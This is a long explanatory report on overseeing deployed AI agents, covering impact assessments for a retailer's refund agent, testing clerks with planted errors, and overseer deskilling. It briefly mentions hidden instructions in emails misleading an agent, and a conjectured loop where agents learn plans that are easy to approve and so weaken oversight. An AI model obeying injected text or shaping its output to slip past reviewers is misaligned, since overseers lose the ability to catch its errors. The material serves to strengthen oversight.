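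Cardell's distinction matters because a review of the terms can't reveal how an agent behaves. In the week before the launch, Reuters reported that Muse had sent a Meta employee a message containing random bank balances. The Paypers adds that most of the faults Reuters reported seem to have come from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

The ICO's arrangement is voluntary, which is its weakness. The statement doesn't specify reporting dates, measures or what result would lead to a suspension. The ICO still has its ordinary legal powers, and Malcolm writes that it will act against organisations that rush to market without considering privacy risks.

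Legal 500 names three kinds of update that can change the legal analysis even if the product's purpose stays the same: giving the agent access to a new data source, letting it take a new action, and reducing human oversight. For example, if an assistant that explains a household's spending starts recommending loans, its provider may need authorisation as a credit broker, because the financial regulator looks at what the agent actually does. An agent that gains access to a user's inbox may process data about people who have written to the user but never used the service.

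An agent's access can also grow without an update. Malcolm notes that data access permissions are dynamic, so a user changes what the agent can do by connecting a calendar or a bank account. Reassessing the agent for each user would be impractical, so the assessment should cover the widest set of permissions that any user can grant.

A business that connects another company's agent to its systems depends heavily on its contract. A retailer might let the agent check an order's status but want a separate assessment before it can start a return. Legal 500 recommends that the contract list the changes that require notice, testing or approval, such as a new category of data or the removal of a confirmation step. The contract should also say who can suspend a single feature and what has to happen before it is restored. However, The Paypers reports that Muse uses the ordinary website of any shop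 that doesn't offer a connection. Such a shop has no contract and can only watch for agents and limit what they can do on its site.

Retailers that run their own agents have guidance too. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* lists refund processing as one possible use. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the CMA expects businesses to have people regularly review how a deployed agent performs, including how it handles refunds and complaints, and to correct it promptly if it breaks the law.

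### Deciding how much review a change needs

Staff who had to complete a full assessment after every change would soon fill in the forms without thinking, as tired overseers do when approving requests. But if a deployer reassessed only after big releases, it would miss small edits with large effects. IMDA added recommendations on change management to version 1.5 of its framework for this reason, and warns that the danger grows as systems become more complex.

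One solution is to match the depth of the review to the change. For the retailer, this might mean (illustrative):

| Review | Typical changes | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| Record and test | Clearer wording in the instructions; a bug fix by the vendor | Notes the new version and reruns the fixed test cases |
| Partial reassessment | A new model; a new kind of product | Updates the affected harms and likelihoods, and reads extra live cases for a few weeks |
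| Full reassessment | A new source of data, a new action, fewer human checks or a new purpose | Repeats the whole assessment before the change goes live |

If a change fails its tests, it moves to the next level. The retailer should also compare each new version with the one it last assessed, not with the one just before it. If a manager raises the limit for refunds that need no approval by €20 a month, each step looks minor, but after ten months the limit has doubled from €200 to €400.

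An assessment can become outdated even if the agent hasn't changed. An audit finding, a serious incident or a rise in complaints may show that the retailer underestimated a risk. Reviewing the assessment on a fixed date also catches gradual changes that nobody recorded, such as a growing share of customers who write in a second language.

### The steps of an assessment

Two voluntary methods describe what a good assessment involves. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from May 2025, gives guidance on when to assess an AI system, who should be responsible, what to document and who should approve the result. It also advises organisations to define in advance which uses they consider sensitive and which they won't allow. HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted in November 2024, focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Organisations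 that use it first analyse the system's context, then hold consultations, rate the risks and plan how to reduce them. They are meant to repeat this work over the system's life.

A deployer that combines them could work in this order:

1. Describe the agent, its permissions and its surroundings, and mark what has changed since the last assessment.
2. List the groups it may affect, including people who never use it.
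3. List how it could harm each group, whether it works as intended, fails or falls into the wrong hands.
4. Consult people from those groups, or organisations that know them, and correct the lists.
5. Rate how severe and how likely each harm is.
6. Choose an indicator for each serious harm, and a threshold at which someone must act.
7. Decide whether to go ahead, go ahead with limits, or stop, and name the person who decided.
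8. Set the next review date and the changes that would bring it forward.

Consultation comes before the ratings because the people affected may know of harms the deployer has missed. Questions should be about the specific change, because a general question about trust in AI could hide important differences. In a survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

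HUDERIA breaks severity into how serious the harm is for each person, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone can reverse it. Keeping these separate from likelihood helps. If the retailer multiplied a severity score by a likelihood score, a rare leak of someone's medical emails could get the same rating as frequent one-day delays. The delays need a faster process, while the leak may be a reason not to give the agent access at all.

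### Reassessing the refund agent

Suppose the retailer plans to let customers connect their email accounts so that its refund agent can find receipts by itself. To speed up decisions, it also plans to stop asking customers to confirm the agent's summary of their claim before the agent decides. The agent's purpose stays the same, but it gains a source of data and loses a human check, so the retailer needs a full reassessment.

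Article 27 of the AI Act doesn't apply, because refunds are not a high-risk use. The GDPR probably does require an assessment, because an inbox contains so much private information. California would also require one if the retailer sold to Californians and met the state's size thresholds.

These entries would change (illustrative):

| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Customers who claim refunds | Also everyone whose emails are in a connected inbox |
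| Data | Orders, claims and the refund policy | Also private emails, which may mention health or debts |
| Main harms | Wrong payments and wrong refusals | Also exposure of private emails, and hidden instructions in an email that mislead the agent |
| Check before a refusal | The customer confirms the summary | None |
| Likelihood of a wrong refusal | Low | Unknown, and probably higher for customers who find it hard to write in English |
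| Indicators | Error rate and average refund | Also refusal rates by customer group, and the number of unrelated emails the agent opens |

The retailer can't consult every customer who has written to it, but it can ask a consumer organisation to speak for them. It can also show the new process to customers who write in a second language. They might point out that they noticed from the summary that the agent had misunderstood them.

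#### Access to the inbox

Suppose the agent also refuses about 220 claims a day, so it decides 2,220 in total and refuses about 10%. If one customer in ten connects an inbox, the agent searches 222 inboxes a day. Even if it copied a private detail into a case note only once in 10,000 searches, the retailer should expect about eight such leaks a year, although the chance for each customer is tiny.

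The assessment should also compare the change with less intrusive ways to reach the same goal. A customer can forward a receipt in a few seconds, which gives the agent the one email it needs, so the retailer should probably drop the plan to connect inboxes. If the retailer goes ahead, it can limit the search to messages from its own address and its couriers, make the agent's access read-only, and end that access when the claim closes.

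One confirmed leak should be enough to suspend inbox access, because the harm is hard to reverse and the retailer loses little by going back to forwarded receipts.

#### The missing confirmation step

Here the retailer needs statistics, because some wrong refusals will occur anyway. Software could sort claims by how fluently the customer writes. Suppose 15% of the week's 15,540 claims, or about 2,330, come from less fluent writers. If the refusal rate for these claims rose to 12.5% while the rate for all others stayed at 10%, the agent would refuse only 58 more claims a week. Ordinary variation could easily hide that 4% increase in total refusals.

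The ratio between the two rates makes the change much easier to see:

12.5% / 10% = 1.25

If the agent treated both groups alike, this ratio would exceed 1.2 by chance in fewer than one week in 200. The retailer could therefore bring back the confirmation step and start an investigation whenever the ratio exceeds 1.2.

A higher refusal rate doesn't prove that the agent is treating anyone unfairly, since the two groups may buy different products or claim at different times. An auditor could check by reading 150 refusals from each group, which takes 15 hours. Suppose 18 of the refusals in the less fluent group were wrong (12%), compared with 6 in the other group (4%). Chance alone would produce such a gap only once or twice in 100 samples. At that rate, the agent would wrongly refuse about 35 of the less fluent customers a week, compared with about 12 if only 4% of the same number of refusals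 were wrong.

The retailer could decide in advance that a result like this suspends the agent's power to refuse claims. The suspension would apply if one group's rate of wrong refusals were at least twice the other's and chance were an unlikely explanation. The agent could still pay valid claims, while clerks decided the 220 a day it would otherwise refuse. This would take 11 hours of work a day, which two clerks could manage. The retailer would also reopen the affected customers' claims that had already been refused.

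The assessment should state the thresholds before the change goes live. Otherwise, a manager who sees a ratio of 1.25 after launch, when the faster process is already saving money, can easily argue that 1.3 was the sensible limit. For the same reason, the person who signs the decision shouldn't be the one whose budget benefits from it. The retailer could schedule the first review four weeks after launch, when it will have data on about 62,000 claims, and the next six months later.

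### Do assessments change decisions?

Most of the evidence comes from older technologies, and it is mixed. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares two US departments that were required by the same law to assess the privacy effects of radio-frequency chips. The State Department produced a cursory assessment of its new electronic passport, and added important protections only after outside experts and members of the public objected. The Department of Homeland Security took its assessment more seriously. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expertise, some independence and standing within the department. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that who does the assessment matters more than its form.

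A long assessment can also miss the main problem. South Wales Police had assessed its live facial recognition before Ed Bridges challenged its use in court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found the data protection assessment deficient because it wrongly assumed that the system didn't interfere unlawfully with people's right to privacy. The court also held that the police had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, as vendors of AI agents often do, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

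Pressure from a regulator can improve an assessment after launch. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, because it suspected that Snap had not properly assessed the risks its chatbot My AI posed to users, many of them teenagers. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case, satisfied with the new assessment and the safeguards. The chatbot stayed available throughout. The assessment improved, but it is harder to tell how much safer users became.

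In Canada, compliance is hard even to measure. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden launched a register of about 300 automated tools in the federal government, which had published fewer than 20 Algorithmic Impact Assessments. Many of the tools may fall outside the directive, which covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions. As with New York City's hiring audits, an outsider can't easily tell whether a tool is exempt or its assessment is missing.

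Environmental impact assessments have the longest record, since governments have required them since the 1970s. In *The Interminable Issue of Effectiveness*, Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004) reviewed research on these assessments and concluded that they had limited influence on the design and approval of projects. One reason was that developers often did them after making the main decisions. The same could easily happen with an agent if the retailer asked for an assessment after engineers had built the inbox connection.

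Andrew Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, expects companies to turn a duty to think about harm into a routine that mainly protects them legally. He still defends impact assessments, partly because they record what companies knew and considered, which helps lawmakers write better rules later. This helps only if someone outside the company can read them. California's regulations require businesses to routinely submit only certain information about their assessments, although the authorities can demand the full reports.

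A deployer can check whether its assessments have become a formality by recording what changed as a result of each one, such as a permission removed, an indicator added or a feature rejected. If ten full reassessments in a row changed nothing, it is more likely that they came too late or that the assessors had no power to reject proposals than that every proposal was good.

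## How can a deployer test whether its overseers catch errors?

An impact assessment may list the clerk who approves large refunds as a safeguard. To justify this, the retailer has to know what share of wrong refunds the clerk stops, which ordinary audits are slow to show. At the illustrative error rate of 1%, about 20 of the 2,000 large refunds the clerk reviews in 20 working days are wrong. If the clerk stops 15 of them, the other 5 are among almost 2,000 approved refunds. An auditor who reads 150 of those approved refunds has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 5.

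### Override rates, response times and outliers

IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight and suggests three indicators. A low override rate may signal rubber-stamping, and short response times may signal automation bias or fatigue. Deployers can also use data analytics to look for "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ markedly from other reviewers' decisions. But all three indicators can have harmless causes.

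The override rate falls by the same amount when the agent improves and when the clerk stops looking (illustrative figures for 2,000 large refunds):

| Situation | Wrong refunds | Share the clerk stops | Override rate | Wrong refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20 | 80% | 0.8% | 4 |
| The agent improves | 10 | 80% | 0.4% | 2 |
| The clerk checks less carefully | 20 | 40% | 0.4% | 12 |

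A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the last two situations apart, although the retailer pays six times as many wrong refunds in one as in the other. The table also assumes that the clerk never rejects a correct refund. If the clerk rejected 1% of correct refunds, this would add about 20 overrides to every row, which is more than the number of wrong refunds the clerk catches.

Response times are slightly more useful. If opening the order and the messages takes 30 seconds, a clerk who approves after four seconds hasn't checked them. Above that minimum, a shorter time could mean that the clerk has stopped reading, has learned where to look, or has a better screen. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people found errors faster with a new display of an agent's work but were not meaningfully more accurate.

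Longer reviews tend to be better ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes its tests didn't reveal. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference is probably time spent fixing the mistake. The amount of typing and cursor movement didn't distinguish good reviews from bad ones, but people spent 62% of the time not typing when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they didn't. An employer that judged diligence by keyboard activity might therefore penalise people who stop to read.

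Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for patterns such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Comparing a clerk with their own past work avoids penalising someone for being quick, but it can't show whether the clerk's decisions are right.

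An unusual pattern in a clerk's decisions is a reason to reread some of them, but it isn't evidence of carelessness. If four clerks reject almost nothing and a fifth rejects 1% of refunds, the fifth may be the only one who reads the messages. Chance also creates outliers. If two equally good clerks each check 500 large refunds in a month, one could easily receive two wrong refunds and the other eight.

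### Planting an error

Planting errors is a more direct test, because the deployer already knows the right answer. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, each tester was shown only one, so the results could measure the group's performance but not any individual's. Scoring an individual overseer requires showing that person many planted errors.

The retailer can take its planted errors from wrong refunds that auditors, customers or alarms have already found. It should include every serious type of error and a range of difficulty, because the score depends largely on which errors are planted. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people resolved the hidden mistake in 8% of attempts at the hardest task and 75% at the easiest. A manager could raise the score by planting easy errors, so an auditor should choose the errors and keep the mix of difficulty the same from month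 to month.

Clerks should know that the retailer plants errors, but not when or which ones. The simplest way to make a convincing case is to copy a closed one, replace the customer's details and change one fact, such as the delivery date. Someone then has to check that the change hasn't created an obvious contradiction, such as a parcel that arrived after the customer returned it. If the clerk can look up the order in other systems, those systems have to show the same false details.

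A planted refund must not pay anyone, even if the clerk approves it. The retailer should block test cases in the payment system itself, so that a fault in the review software can't release the money. It should also keep them out of customer emails and the statistics for real refunds. If the software alters a live case instead of a copy, the clerk has to review the true version afterwards, because a real customer is waiting. Airports that show their baggage screeners false threats do something similar. When a screener finds one, the system removes it and the screener inspects the same bag again.

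When a clerk misses an error, the clerk and a supervisor should find out whether the request lacked a necessary fact, or whether the clerk overlooked a fact that was there or misread the policy. If every clerk misses the same error, the retailer should check first whether the screen or the policy is at fault. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that repeated misses could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining.

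Feedback may also help by itself. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden mistakes they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Since everyone received the feedback, practice could also explain the improvement.

One objection is that planted errors use up attention that real cases need, as unnecessary approval requests do in Turan's model. Two planted refunds for every 100 real ones add only six minutes to five hours of daily review. Planted errors would be harder to justify for someone who reviews only a few complicated cases a day.

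### How precise is the score?

Suppose a clerk catches 30 of 40 planted errors, a detection rate of 75% with a 95% interval from about 60% to 86%. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, the clerk probably lets through 3 to 8 of the 20 wrong refunds in the same period, at a cost of €1,100 to €3,200.

A deployer that plants two errors a day would need 20 working days to collect this result. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 290 planted errors, or seven months.

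A score from 40 cases is therefore a poor basis for a decision about one person. Suppose the retailer sets a pass mark of 70%, or 28 of 40. A clerk whose true catch rate is 75% would fail about 18% of the time by chance, and one whose true rate is 60% would pass about 13% of the time. Pooling several clerks' results gives a useful estimate sooner, but only for the team as a whole.

### Why catching errors isn't enough

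A clerk who rejected every refund would catch all 40 planted errors. Signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how people tell a signal from background noise, deals with this by counting mistakes in both directions. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies the theory to airport screeners. For the refund clerk, the four possible outcomes are:

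| | The clerk rejects it | The clerk approves it |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The refund is correct | False alarm | Correct approval |

The hit rate is the share of wrong refunds that the clerk rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct refunds that the clerk rejects. A common measure of how well someone tells them apart is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

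Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, so their d′ is zero however often they reject. Three illustrative clerks who each review 2,000 refunds, 20 of them wrong, would compare like this:

| Clerk | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Wrong refunds stopped | Correct refunds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
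| Selective | 75% | 2% | 2.7 | 15 | 40 |
| Suspicious | 95% | 20% | 2.5 | 19 | 396 |
| Rejects 90% at random | 90% | 90% | 0 | 18 | 1,782 |

The selective clerk would rank last on hit rate alone. The suspicious clerk is almost as good as the selective clerk at telling wrong refunds from correct ones, but needs much less evidence to reject one. The amount of evidence a clerk needs is the criterion in the theory, and where it should lie depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Here, stopping four more wrong refunds is unlikely to be worth turning away 356 more customers who were owed their money.

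False alarms are fairly quick to measure. The selective clerk rejects only 55 refunds in 20 working days, and an auditor could recheck all of them in under three hours.

### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have the longest experience with planted errors. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to 1–4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn at once whether the software added it. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training.

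*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined results from one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The data cover 1,199,838 false threats and 728 screeners, who knew that the airport was monitoring them.

They first asked how many false threats it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It reached 0.7, enough for a first indication, after about 100 false threats per screener. For decisions with consequences for an individual, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 on average. They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

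r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

If the retailer's clerks differed as much as these screeners, a test with 40 planted errors would have a reliability of (0.4 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.48. Roughly half the variation between clerks' scores would be noise.

They then compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the items across almost 1,200 tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on false threats had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that planted errors measure a real skill, although an earlier study by other researchers found this link in only one of two data sets. Hit rates were higher for false threats than in covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of false threats probably finds fewer than 90% of real ones.

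The airport data have no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners also stop bags for harmless reasons such as too much liquid. This makes it hard to tell whether a screener with a high hit rate was better at detection or just pressed the button more often.

The test also became less informative over time. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 false threats in the first half-year and 189 in the last, because average hit rates had risen and screeners differed less from one another. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport used a library of about 1,000 for each type of machine. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

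Some false threats are also recognisable as fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% showed an artefact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had placed it in a bag. They warn that screeners might learn to look for artefacts instead of threats. A refund clerk could likewise learn to look for unusually tidy order histories instead of errors if every planted case had one.

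### Do planted errors change what they measure?

Airports also use false threats because people tend to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. After later experiments, published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect mainly to people needing more evidence before they reported a target. People could still tell targets from other objects about as well.

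Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty keystrokes. Wolfe's group later found that even when people could correct themselves, they still often missed rare targets in a harder task that resembled baggage screening. Both results support giving the refund clerk a few minutes to take back an approval before the payment goes out, though this wouldn't prevent every miss.

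Wrong refunds, at one in 100, are as rare as the rarest tools in the 2005 experiment. If the retailer tested its clerks on a special set of cases, half of them wrong, the clerks would probably do better than they do at work. Planting two errors a day in the ordinary queue avoids most of this problem. The clerk then sees about 3 wrong refunds among 102, close to the 2.9% of bags that carried false threats at the airport. Planting errors may also help the clerk catch real ones, as long as the clerk can't tell the two apart. But if the retailer stops planting errors after a good result, that result may no longer hold.

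Some of the airport evidence may not carry over to people who read an agent's trace:

- A screener searches one image for known kinds of object and decides within seconds. A clerk has to compare documents and apply a policy.
- A gun in a bag is clearly a threat, but two competent clerks may disagree about whether €60 is fair for a damaged lamp. Planted errors work best where the policy gives a definite answer.
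- A bag contains no argument for letting it through, while an agent may supply a convincing reason for a wrong payment.
- A new version of the agent may make mistakes that nobody has seen before. A test built from last year's errors can't measure whether clerks would notice them.

### How well do people find errors by agents?

Studies of people overseeing AI agents are recent and small. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant six Python tasks in random order. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a mistake that the visible checks caught in two, and had a silent mistake that they missed in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent mistakes (39%).

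Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling success from failure. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent mistake in place, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A deployer therefore can't judge how well its overseers are doing by asking how sure they are. Programming skill was a better guide. Beginners resolved 17% of silent mistakes and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

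A visible failure may sharpen people's attention only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of this drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, it is a reason to space out planted errors, because several in a row would test an overseer who is already alert.

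Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied an agent that looks things up on the web. In one of their three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's final answers were right, using three displays of how it had reached them. They could also say they had too little information to tell.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
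| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart, which emphasised that process most, had the worst result. Each display came with different questions, so part of the gap between displays may reflect how hard the questions were. In a further study of 12 people, the researchers tested the faster display mentioned earlier. Participants who missed an error with it were more confident that the agent was right.

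Wrong work was far more common in both experiments than the retailer's 1%, so the research on rare targets suggests that people at work might do worse than the participants. But a refund clerk who sees the same kind of case every day may know it better than the participants knew theirs.

### Using the results fairly

Measuring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. They warn that an employer could reuse the data for other purposes, such as performance evaluation. Buser and colleagues report that some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

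Penalties also make the scores less trustworthy. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. Clerks with a target for response time could leave each request open for three minutes and then approve it unread. If their pay depended on catching planted errors, they could warn each other about the latest ones or reject every doubtful refund. Counting false alarms would expose the unnecessary rejections but not the warnings.

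A low score may not be the clerk's fault. Like Green, Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that blame can fall on people who lack the power to prevent a failure, and calls them "moral crumple zones". It argues that the builders and deployers of agents should share responsibility for oversight. On this view, the retailer should use planted errors mainly to test its own arrangements, such as the layout of the request or the number of cases per shift. It still needs some individual results, because a team average can hide one clerk who approves everything.

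The retailer could reduce these problems with a few rules:

- It tells clerks what it measures and why, and consults them before it starts.
- Managers see team results, while individual results go to the clerk and a trainer.
- Scores don't affect pay or discipline, and the retailer deletes individual records after a fixed period.
- Nobody acts on an individual's score until it rests on enough cases.
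- An auditor regularly replaces planted errors and compares the score with what audits find among real refunds.

Nobody seems to have tested such a package with people who oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues say more work is needed on how to apply this kind of monitoring, given its risks. IMDA recommends its indicators without reporting how well they identify poor oversight. The airport research shows that scores can predict performance when screeners know about the monitoring, but it tests the safeguards less thoroughly and doesn't compare airports that penalise low scores with airports that only offer training.

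## How can people stay able to oversee agents over the years?

The retailer can plant errors to measure how many mistakes a clerk catches this month, but it will also need people who can catch them in three years, after its agent has paid more than two million refunds. People learn to recognise a bad refund mainly by deciding refunds themselves, and the agent now does most of that work. Researchers disagree about how much existing skill people lose this way, but they have better evidence that AI help can keep people from acquiring a skill.

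### The ironies of automation

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about people who run automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people badly prepared for both tasks.

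Taking over requires skills that fade without use. "Ironies of Automation" cites studies in which experienced operators brought a plant smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to take over, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

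Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. Bainbridge adds that people develop a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need to know its current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that.

Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do this kind of monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

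Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Her paper is a short argument with no new data. Experiments support its claims about vigilance and manual skill, but she reports only "some concern" that the first generation of overseers relies on skills learned from manual work, which later generations won't have. This idea matters most for the retailer. Its current clerks decided refunds for years before the agent arrived, but a clerk it hires next year may never have done so.

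### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also suggest that the damage could feed on itself, because developers train AI models on human feedback. They call this loop "potential", and the evidence for its steps varies a good deal:

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Long use of AI weakens the skills an overseer needs | Disputed for existing skills; stronger for skills people are still learning |
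| Tired or less skilled overseers approve more bad actions | Some support from experiments, though not from studies that follow overseers for years |
| Developers treat those approvals as a sign that the agent did well | Developers commonly train on human feedback, but how far they use careless approvals of agents' actions is unclear |
| Training then favours plans and summaries that are easy to approve | Conjecture for agents; people do prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them |
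| Those plans and summaries weaken oversight further | Conjecture |

Suppose the retailer's vendor trains the next version of the refund agent on the clerk's decisions. If a careless clerk stops only 8 of 20 wrong refunds, the training data would list the other 12 as correct, and the agent would learn that most of its mistakes were fine. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of quality before using them for training. The retailer's contract could therefore require the vendor to train only on decisions an auditor has confirmed.

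The loop occurs only if every step in it occurs, so it is much less certain than the claim that people get worse at a task they no longer do. That claim can be true even if no developer trains on approvals.

### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can assist by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), as Sánchez reports in *Augmentation or erosion* (2026).

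The study wasn't randomised, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

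A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
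| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times their odds before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The adjusted estimate from the Polish study was 0.69. A lasting loss that large therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible, and the two studies measured different things.

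Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. This is less reassuring for a deployer than for a hospital that withdraws its AI, because people who oversee a running agent keep working with AI, as the Polish doctors did. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

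Two other studies offer evidence against deskilling. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held up over three years after AI was introduced, though doctors may also have improved with time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

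In all these studies, the doctor still examines the whole bowel and makes the decisions. A refund agent takes over much more of the work, so the results may understate the effect on people who only approve what an agent has done.

### Do people learn less with AI help?

Researchers have run randomised experiments on this question. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors, all of which a person needs to check an agent's code. The AI group scored 17% lower, or two grade points, and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The study was done at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result goes against its commercial interest.

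Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns of use. In three of them, people kept thinking for themselves, for example by asking for explanations, and average scores were between 65% and 86%. In the other three, average scores were between 24% and 39%. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have scored higher anyway.

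In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group finished faster and with more accurate results, but scored much lower on questions about their own code, even though they had been able to review each edit and read the agent's summaries. When the students then had to extend their games without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first versions.

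Students with more background knowledge understood their code better in both groups. But with the agent, their first games were no more accurate than beginners' games, so an employer who sees only the finished work can't tell who understands it. The study was limited to one short project with a model that is now old, and it had no group without AI.

People may also try less hard after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, participants solved fraction problems with or without AI, and the AI group then lost access to it without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 71% and the others 77%. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as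 people without AI. People are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the result probably reflects missed practice and reduced effort.

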